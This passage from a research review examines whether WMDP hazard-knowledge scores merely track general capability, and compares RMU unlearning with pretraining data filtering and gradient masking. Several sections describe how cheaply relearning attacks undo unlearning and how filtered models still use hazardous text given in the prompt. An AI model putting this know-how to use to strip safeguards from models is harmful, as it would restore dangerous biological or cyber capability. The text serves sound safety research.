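Places with more black residents had much higher illiteracy, but the correlation between being black and being illiterate was only about a fifth as large among individuals as it was across places. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, even though immigrants themselves were more likely to be illiterate. In Robinson's census figures, about 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Divisions with more immigrants probably had less illiteracy because many immigrants settled in regions where most other people could read.

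Robinson also showed why such results are possible. The figures for a region give the share of its residents who are immigrants and the share who are illiterate, but not how many people are both. Many different combinations fit the same totals. His equation, rearranged, is

*r* = η<sub>X</sub>η<sub>Y</sub>*r*<sub>e</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²)√(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²)*r*<sub>w</sub>

Here *r* is the correlation among all individuals, *r*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between regions, and *r*<sub>w</sub> is the average correlation among people within a region. The two η terms measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by region. When people within a region differ a lot, the η terms are small and *r* depends mostly on *r*<sub>w</sub>, which regional totals don't reveal. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 article on epidemiology, gives a made-up example with a correlation of 0.998 between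 group averages and −0.072 between individuals.

The inference from WMDP resembles the one Robinson criticised, because both use one kind of comparison to answer a question that requires another. Places with many immigrants differ from places with few in much more than immigration, just as strong models differ from weak ones in size, training data and developer.

But the two cases differ. Robinson's groups were collections of people, and the census already held the individual data he needed. Ren and colleagues compared single models, which have no smaller members to correlate. To see what can be changed in one model, someone has to create a second version of it with different training. Even individual data wouldn't have told Robinson what would happen if a particular person's circumstances changed. The problem with WMDP is therefore closer to ordinary confounding, in which a third factor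 drives two others, than to the ecological fallacy in its strict sense.

Robinson's lesson also has limits. According to Harvard Medical School, public-health researchers who re-examined his study accepted his calculation but thought later readers had overinterpreted it. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that individual-level associations are always closer to the causal truth than group-level ones. Comparisons across models can also be informative, as long as nobody uses them to infer what changing one model would do.

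### A measure that means different things across models and within one

Ren and colleagues' results on calibration are a good example of this difference. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in each of a set of answers gets about 70% of them right.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. In the simplest version, a model is right with probability *p* and always states the confidence *q*. Its Brier score is then

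(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is calibration error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, depends only on accuracy and shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Three made-up cases show how they combine.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, underconfident | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
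| Weak model, overconfident | 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Weak model after correction | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The corrected weak model is perfectly calibrated but still has a worse Brier score than the badly calibrated strong one. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, so ranking models by Brier score largely ranks them by accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone was 20.1%.

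The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating one model. The weak model's accuracy stayed at 60%, so the whole improvement in its Brier score, from 0.33 to 0.24, came from better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this use but call comparisons across models highly misleading. The Brier score's 95.5% correlation with general capability is even higher than WMDP's, but developers can still improve a model's calibration without changing its accuracy.

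WMDP scores largely follow general capability across models. In a matched comparison where capability stays the same, a fall in the score must have another cause, such as a loss of hazard knowledge or damage specific to the test. Researchers therefore still need other measures of the same knowledge.

Ren and colleagues argue that the norm of holding the model constant in such comparisons tends to erode. Early research on how well image models handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later studies drifted towards measures that didn't. If a safety score becomes popular and rises with capability, developers have a strong incentive to improve it by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, though they acknowledge that the norm has survived in some areas, such as research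 on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

This is a fair warning about how people use benchmarks, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a comparison that held the model constant. It also applies less directly to WMDP, where greater capability normally makes the safety score worse. The more likely misuse of WMDP is to present a weak model's low hazard score as the result of a safety measure. Publishing the score of the same model without the safety measure would expose this.

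### Does a link across so many families reflect a real dependence?

A sceptic can accept all this and still see the correlation as evidence that hazard knowledge is hard to separate from general capability. The 26 models came from eight developers, who used different designs and data. If the two were easy to separate, the sceptic would argue, surely at least one developer would have produced a capable model with little knowledge of pathogens.

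Research on image recognition gives this argument some support. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on other sets of images. Among 78 standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of the test almost perfectly. Another 86 models had been developed with techniques meant to make them more robust. Most of these techniques did not raise a model's accuracy on natural changes in the images above what its ImageNet accuracy predicted. Here a strong correlation did reflect something that was hard to change, at least with the methods people had tried.

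The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied data. One scored 2.1 percentage points above the line and another 1.5 points, although some models with much more data didn't rise above it at all. CLIP, a later OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions, departed much further from the trend. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several possible reasons separately and found that the choice of training images explained most of the gain. It ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites earlier experiments on models that learn from images and text, which showed that understanding robustness requires controlling for the training data.

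The 78 standard models had very different designs but learned from the same ImageNet training set. Their near-perfect line showed that changing the design made little difference, but it couldn't show what would happen if the data changed. Language models from different developers don't share one dataset, but they learn from much of the same web, so the correlation across them is little evidence of what would happen if part of that web data were left out.

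In the causal model, a high correlation is evidence that *b* is small only if exposure varied a lot among models of similar capability. If many models were spread evenly from *G* = 0 to *G* = 10, and half of the developers, chosen at random, removed all hazardous text, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.60 in the column of the first table where texts matter most, but only to 0.98 in the other column. If the correlation stayed high after many serious attempts to remove such text, that would be good evidence for the sceptic. Without such attempts, the correlation is the same in both columns.

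There is little evidence that many developers made changes aimed at hazard knowledge. Most of the 26 chat models were released before WMDP, so their developers couldn't have used this test. For newer models, Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. The documentation for six described some selection of data for safety, in anything from a few sentences to a dedicated section, and the other four didn't mention it. Some of the six described selection at later stages of training, which would leave the initial training data unchanged.

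This evidence is indirect. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have done something without reporting it, and none of their ten families is in Ren and colleagues' set. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers use basic data filtering, but such filtering often targets pornography or abusive language and would leave most microbiology papers in place. It seems reasonable to conclude that few developers had tried hard to separate hazard knowledge from general capability, though some may have.

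The lack of attempts doesn't show that an attempt would succeed. The correlation is just as compatible with the column in which removing the texts lowers the score by only eight points. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless texts that pass a filter. If it can, *a* is large. They also question how well filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as they do in attacking and defending computer systems. So *b* may differ between biology and cybersecurity, and only interventions can measure it.

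### The opposite error

Removing hazard knowledge from one model also doesn't refute the trend across models. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports an intervention that lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. This shows that a model with that level of general ability can score poorly on the cybersecurity test, but stronger models may still usually have more hazard knowledge when nobody intervenes.

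In the first table, the developer who leaves out the hazardous texts gets a model that scores 33% or 57%. A second developer who trains an equally capable model in the usual way still gets one that scores 65%. The trend is therefore the right basis for forecasting the second developer's model. The first developer's success is a reason to lower that forecast only if the second developer is likely to copy the method.

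However, the trend depends on what developers do. If many of them began removing hazard knowledge to different degrees, capability would predict hazard scores less well. Ren and colleagues recommend regularly rechecking how closely safety benchmarks follow capability as new training techniques come into use. A correlation measured in 2024 reflects how the models in that sample were trained, so it is useful for forecasting only while developers keep training models that way.

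## How far can unlearning lower the score of a finished model?

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Their 2024 results were the first to show that a model's WMDP score can fall almost to chance while its general capability stays nearly the same.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the model's parameters so that texts on hazardous subjects produce activations that later layers can't use, while other texts produce nearly the same activations as before.

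RMU needs target texts, which represent the knowledge to remove, and retained texts, which represent everything the model should keep. For the target texts, Li and colleagues used biology research papers and, for cybersecurity, passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as detailed material on offensive hacking. For the retained texts, they used Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to retain, but RMU worked better when the retained texts were clearly different from the target texts, because similar texts risked teaching the model what it had just lost. RMU doesn't train on the WMDP questions.

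Training minimises a loss with two parts:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = the average over target tokens *t* of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *cu*‖²

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = the average over retained tokens *t* of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖²

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + α*L*<sub>retain</sub>

Here *h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) stands for the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, and *h*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) for those of the original model at the same layer. The vector *u* is a random direction, fixed throughout training, and *c* sets its length. The first part of the loss pulls the activations for every target text towards the same meaningless vector. The second part penalises any change in the activations for retained texts. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

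Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral 8x7B and at layer 15 in Yi-34B. In each model, they updated parameters only in that layer and the two before it.

### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues targeted biology and cybersecurity. They didn't target chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent before and after RMU.

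| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
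| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Each pair of numbers compares the same model before and after RMU, so the difference comes from RMU. The models lost 82% to 89% of their margin above chance in biology and 79% to 84% in cybersecurity, while their overall MMLU scores fell by only one or two points.

A correlation across models can't provide this kind of evidence. Before unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B scored higher than Zephyr-7B on both MMLU and WMDP biology, as the trend predicts. Afterward, Yi-34B still scored 12.5 points higher than the original Zephyr-7B on MMLU, but its biology score was less than half of the original Zephyr-7B's.

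RMU does not seem to have lowered the scores by damaging the models' ability to handle multiple-choice questions. WMDP's chemistry questions have the same format, and those scores barely moved in two models and fell by about three points in the third. The models also remained about as good at conversation, as measured by MT-Bench. LLMU, an older unlearning method, did cause general damage when Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, lowering the model's MMLU score by 13.4 points and its biology score by only 4.2.

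### The cost to related subjects

Most of the harm that RMU did doesn't show up in the overall MMLU score. Zephyr-7B lost 26.5 points in virology and 20 in computer security, but these are only two of the exam's 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, the two losses would lower the average by only 0.8 points. After RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B did about as well as random guessing on introductory virology questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much.

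More recent methods haven't clearly reduced this side effect. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied twelve methods to Llama-3.1-8B. They measured accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on three related MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. They then gave eleven of the unlearned models a fixed, modest amount of further training to see how much of the WMDP score would return.

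| Method | Fall in WMDP accuracy | Fall in related subjects | WMDP points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 28% | 27 |
| Adaptive RMU, a later version | 54% | 49% | 30 |
| NPO, SimNPO and DPO | 9% to 32% | 7% to 23% | 6 or more |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA | 55% to 59% | 57% to 59% | 0 to 1 |
| ATU, Obliviate and RSV | about 0% | 0% to 2% | about 0 |

The falls are relative to the original accuracy, so a fall of about 55% brings the WMDP score down to chance. Of the twelve methods, RMU had the largest gap between the damage to the target domain and the damage to related subjects. Even so, it damaged the related subjects about as much as it had in 2024, when Zephyr-7B's average over the same three subjects also fell by 28%. The outcome depends on the model as well as the method. In the study of twelve methods, RMU barely changed the internal workings of the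 larger Qwen3-32B.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning reduces accuracy on topics beyond its target. They started from 584 topics in WMDP's biology section, found the Wikipedia articles closest to each one, and generated about 353,000 questions at increasing distances from the target. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell most on topics near the target, and for nearly all the methods the loss shrank with distance. It shrank smoothly with ELM, but TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses even on distant topics.

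Accuracy on WMDP fell much further than accuracy on the closest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods suppress particular ways of phrasing a subject and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. Part of the gap could also reflect precision, because a Wikipedia article about a pathogen contains many harmless facts that a good method should preserve. Either way, a WMDP score near chance doesn't mean the model has lost as much knowledge of the surrounding subject.

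Unlearning can also lower a score too far. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a review of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge, such as the command that changes a file's permissions. A model with 58% accuracy would score about 30% if it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest. The same calculation gives 28% to 29% for Li and colleagues' three models, almost exactly their scores after RMU. But questions about basic commands are easier than most, so a method that removed only hazardous knowledge would probably leave a higher score. Some of the fall in the cybersecurity score was therefore probably due to a loss of harmless knowledge, as the computer security results also suggest.

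### Erased or suppressed?

Unlearning can lower a score by erasing the knowledge from the model's parameters, or by leaving it there and stopping the model from using it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds an intermediate case, where the knowledge is weaker but still present. Only full erasure would protect against someone who has the model's parameters, and the survey describes achieving it as an open challenge.

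Li and colleagues found some evidence of erasure. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from an unlearned model's activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one hazardous question in each subject. The search succeeded quickly on the original model and failed on the unlearned one. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

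The design of RMU makes that conclusion doubtful. It scrambles activations at an early layer, so a probe at a later layer receives only scrambled input. The later layers' parameters are unchanged and may still store the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers. They also found that RMU works by making the activations larger, and that the direction hardly matters.

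*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that RMU mostly works by flooding the model with noise whenever the text concerns a hazardous subject. When the noise was removed, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. RMU therefore seems to suppress much of this knowledge and remove some of it more deeply.

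The target texts give another reason to doubt that RMU deletes facts one by one. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The check is crude because it can't match answers made up of numbers or short words. Still, RMU removed about four-fifths of the models' margin above chance in cybersecurity, apparently including on many questions that its target texts didn't cover. This fits a method that disrupts anything resembling the target subject, which would also explain the damage to computer security.

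A model can score low without having any knowledge erased. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score slightly more than RMU did. It redirects activations while the model runs and changes no parameters, so all the knowledge is still stored.

*SoK* (2025), another survey, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. It notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may damage other abilities. But Pan and Wang write that methods that change parameters often suppress behaviour and leave the knowledge in place.

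### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the amount of further training, measured in tokens, computation or money, needed to restore what an intervention removed. Researchers can use it to measure how thorough the removal was. A model that still stores the knowledge should need only a little training to recover it, while one that has lost it would have to learn it again.

Unlearning has usually taken little further training to undo. Li and colleagues found that further training restored the cybersecurity score of Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, after unlearning. They designed RMU for companies that keep their parameters private and can apply unlearning just before release, and they say it does not protect models whose parameters anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues, who compare data filtering with a related method called circuit breaking, say that existing techniques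 of this kind can consistently be undone in several hundred training steps or fewer.

Ataee and Triantafillou's results suggest that further training can restore all the accuracy that unlearning removed. If a 55% relative fall took Llama-3.1-8B to chance (25%), its original accuracy must have been about 56%. The 48% relative fall from RMU was then about 27 percentage points, and further training restored 27 points.

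A score that returns after further training doesn't prove that the model kept the knowledge, because the training may have taught it the answers again. Researchers can check by testing the model on facts that the further training didn't cover. If accuracy on those facts also returns, the model probably still knew them after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used a test of this kind to compare models. Those that had also received its new technique, MCU, regained less accuracy, even though all the models had scored nearly the same after unlearning.

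A score that stays low can be just as misleading. In Ataee and Triantafillou's table, gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA look the most durable only because they wrecked the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such a model is not robust in any meaningful sense. The effort needed to restore the knowledge is informative only if the model has kept its performance in the retained domain. Even then, the measured effort is an upper limit, since someone may later find an easier way.

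*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes unlearning as a choice between leaving knowledge that people can recover and causing damage well beyond the target. Some newer work is more hopeful. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a method called JensUn on questions about five factual topics. After further training on other material, accuracy on the removed facts was 3% with JensUn and 23% with RMU. In a harder test, where the further training covered two of the five topics, accuracy on the other three rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. But these tests didn't use WMDP, and a handful of narrow topics is probably much easier to isolate than all of hazardous biology.

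Developers can also use more compute to make the removed knowledge harder to recover. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one, so that the new model copies its behaviour without inheriting the parameters that may still store the knowledge. Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding version called UNDO partly corrupts the unlearned model's parameters and then trains the corrupted model to imitate the unlearned one. More corruption means that the repair needs more training, but it also makes the repaired model more resistant to relearning. The experiments that measured this trade-off removed a language or arithmetic from the model, but UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP more resistant to relearning.

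RMU shows that a model can have a lower WMDP score than the trend across models implies for its level of general capability, at least for the models tested. It doesn't show that such a model can lack the knowledge, because most of the knowledge RMU appeared to remove seems to be easy to recover. In the causal model, RMU may have left the effects of exposure, *D*, largely in place and only blocked their influence on the score. A company that keeps its parameters private may still find RMU useful. But to find out whether a capable model can do without the knowledge, researchers need a model that never learned it.

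## How far does leaving hazardous texts out of training lower the score?

Data filtering is a cleaner test than unlearning of whether a model can be capable without hazard knowledge, because a filtered model was never trained on the texts that the filter removed. Its correct answers to hazard questions must come from guessing, reasoning from other knowledge, or hazardous texts that the filter missed.

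This method is expensive because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues did all their training under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as target texts for unlearning. They had Llama 3.3 70B pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of these papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them became a candidate for removal.

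Training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second used 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and the rest mostly academic writing and instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual in the second stage so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP, which left more knowledge for the filters to keep out.

The stronger filter removed every candidate, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weaker filter also removed every candidate in the first stage. In the second, it passed the candidates to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise hazard-related biology, and removed only those the classifier flagged (4.96% of the documents).

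Filtering added little to the computation needed for training. A text search using the word list cleared more than 90% of documents, so the classifier processed only the rest. Even a version that used the classifier in both stages needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The word list was deliberately broad. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the hazard-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. It includes terms such as "microcephaly", "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so filtering also removed a lot of ordinary biology and medicine from the training data. To keep the length of training equal, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on some of the remaining texts twice.

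The filter was also well matched to the test, because its terms came from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. It might work less well on hazardous texts that use different vocabulary.

### What the filtered models scored

The table gives accuracy in per cent on three versions of WMDP's biology section and on four general benchmarks. PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

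| Test | Unfiltered | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.79 | 41.16 | 39.91 |
| WMDP biology, without the shortcut questions | 43.20 | 33.87 | 34.68 |
| WMDP biology, without answer options | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
| MMLU | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 |

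The stronger filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full test, and all of it on the version without answer options. On that version, both filtered models scored within sampling error of the 25% expected from guessing.

In the causal model, this means that exposure to the texts that the filter removed accounts for about half of the margin when questions come with answer options and nearly all of it when they don't. The rest probably comes from ordinary biology, exam technique and hazardous texts that the filter missed. Missed texts are unlikely to explain most of the rest, because they should also have raised scores on the version without options. But that version is harder and may not detect a little knowledge.

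A failed experiment also suggests that exam technique affects WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers with false facts, hoping that training a model on these versions would make the true facts harder for it to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The models couldn't have learned correct answers from false papers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

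The filters did little damage to general ability. The stronger one lowered the score on MMLU by 1.7 points, and four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the filtered material. On average across the four general benchmarks, the model with the stronger filter scored half a point below the unfiltered model, and the one with the weaker filter scored 1.8 points above it. Differences this small may be due to chance, since there was only one model for each filter and the two filtered models differ by almost seven points on LAMBADA.

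RMU lowered scores on the full biology test much further, but it disrupts how a model processes anything that resembles the target subject. This probably also stops the model from reasoning about the answer options, which a filtered model can still do. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar difference with circuit breaking, which also scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous texts. It produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did but slightly higher scores when the questions had no options, so a lower multiple-choice score doesn't show that knowledge was removed more thoroughly.

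The main limitation is that even the unfiltered model was weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on WMDP biology, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, scored 72.43% in their tests. The experiment shows that a model of modest ability can lack most of this knowledge and remain as good at other things, but it doesn't show whether a leading model could.

### Anthropic's experiment

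In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic covered a wider range of hazards by filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and they removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool of text, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

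In a medium-sized model, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because accuracy above the 25% chance level fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant decline in prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole or its chemistry and biology questions.

Filtering lowered the score, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, but by less. This is probably partly because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues report a threshold at which no harmless ability suffered. Their unfiltered model's score also had little room to fall. On the simple guessing assumption, that model could answer only about 12% of the questions, and the filtered one about 8%.

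Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents, just ahead of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they combined the two in a two-step filter. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained with no filter. The small classifier worked better on its own, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

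### How much training puts the knowledge back?

If a model never learned something, further training on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, the models' hazard scores didn't change. The same training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, which suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

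The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the 24,453 target papers in two passes. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than the few hundred steps that usually undo unlearning. They report that the models showed substantial resistance to relearning the material throughout.

That amount of training is still small, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that up to 10,000 steps recovered the lost performance in the same experiment. They estimate that one such run costs about $50, for ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip at $5 an hour.

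The filtered models could learn the subject from the papers, so the small amount of training they needed doesn't mean they had kept the knowledge. Even if unlearning removed the knowledge perfectly, restoring it would take no more training than teaching the subject from scratch. The amount of training a filtered model needs is therefore a useful benchmark for how thorough unlearning is.

The $50 covers only computing, for someone who already has the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the texts may be the real obstacle, because WMDP was already expensive to produce and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. However, the papers in this experiment came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the expense is more in selecting texts than in obtaining them. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could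 almost certainly run several thousand. For a model that anyone can download, filtering mainly hinders people who lack the data or the skill to train it.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a target paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

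Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract. A model with both safeguards therefore lacked the stored knowledge and had trouble using it when it was given in the prompt. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training on the target papers with putting the abstract in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. A model could still help that person understand and apply it, and an AI agent with a search tool could find the document for them. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit, by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for approved users only.

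### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

The accuracy of the labels that identify hazardous texts limits how well filtering works. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method for cases in which some labels are wrong or missing. The model still trains on the hazardous texts, but the method steers what it learns from them into a small set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training.

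Models learn by adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces their prediction error. That direction is called the gradient, and masking it means setting it to zero, so that the parameter stays as it was. The rule depends on how a text is labelled:

| Text | Dedicated parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Change | Stay fixed |
| Labelled as safe | Switched off | Change |
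| Unlabelled | Change | Change |

The procedure in the second row trains the model to work without the dedicated parameters, so deleting them later does little harm. The procedure in the third row makes the method tolerant of missing labels. Once the dedicated parameters have specialised in the target subject, an unlabelled text on that subject changes them much more than an ordinary text does. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the changes.

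The researchers first tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After they deleted the dedicated parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same texts, the model would have learned from all of them.

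A second test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, but the labels are imperfect because articles on other topics also contain some biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each subject, the table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict texts as well as the filtered model does. A higher figure means more knowledge was lost.

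| Subject | Biology filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 95% | about 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. It damaged knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did, but more than the biology filter did. It also slightly slowed the learning of general knowledge. The slowdown figures for filtering are negative because the filtered models trained on more text about other topics in place of the biology.

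If every label is right, filtering is the better choice. In the Spanish experiment, gradient masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter but did more harm to the model's English. Gradient masking did better once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to bring the Wikipedia models back to the original performance. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens, the one with the biology filter needed 85 million, and those with the strict filter or gradient masking needed 92 million. Judged against a model never trained on the texts, gradient masking had removed the knowledge, while RMU had mostly hidden it.

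These models were too small for WMDP scores to mean much, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related method and tested it on an 800-million-parameter model by removing knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject has its own removable module, so a developer can train the model once and offer different versions to different users.

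Roland and colleagues then withheld half of the labels. The filtered model predicted texts on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model trained with the new method. Both models had learned a lot of what they were supposed to lack, so both methods still need good labels.

### Which hazards does filtering suit?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn without any rare document. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it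 complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

The same reasoning probably applies to skills, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't test them. Only a few papers report which mutations appeared in a particular influenza experiment, and a model is unlikely to work them out by itself. But a model can practise the code reading needed to find a flaw in a program on millions of harmless examples. In the causal model, facts have a large *b* and skills a large *a*, so leaving out hazardous texts should lower the score on a test of facts much more than the score on a test of skill.

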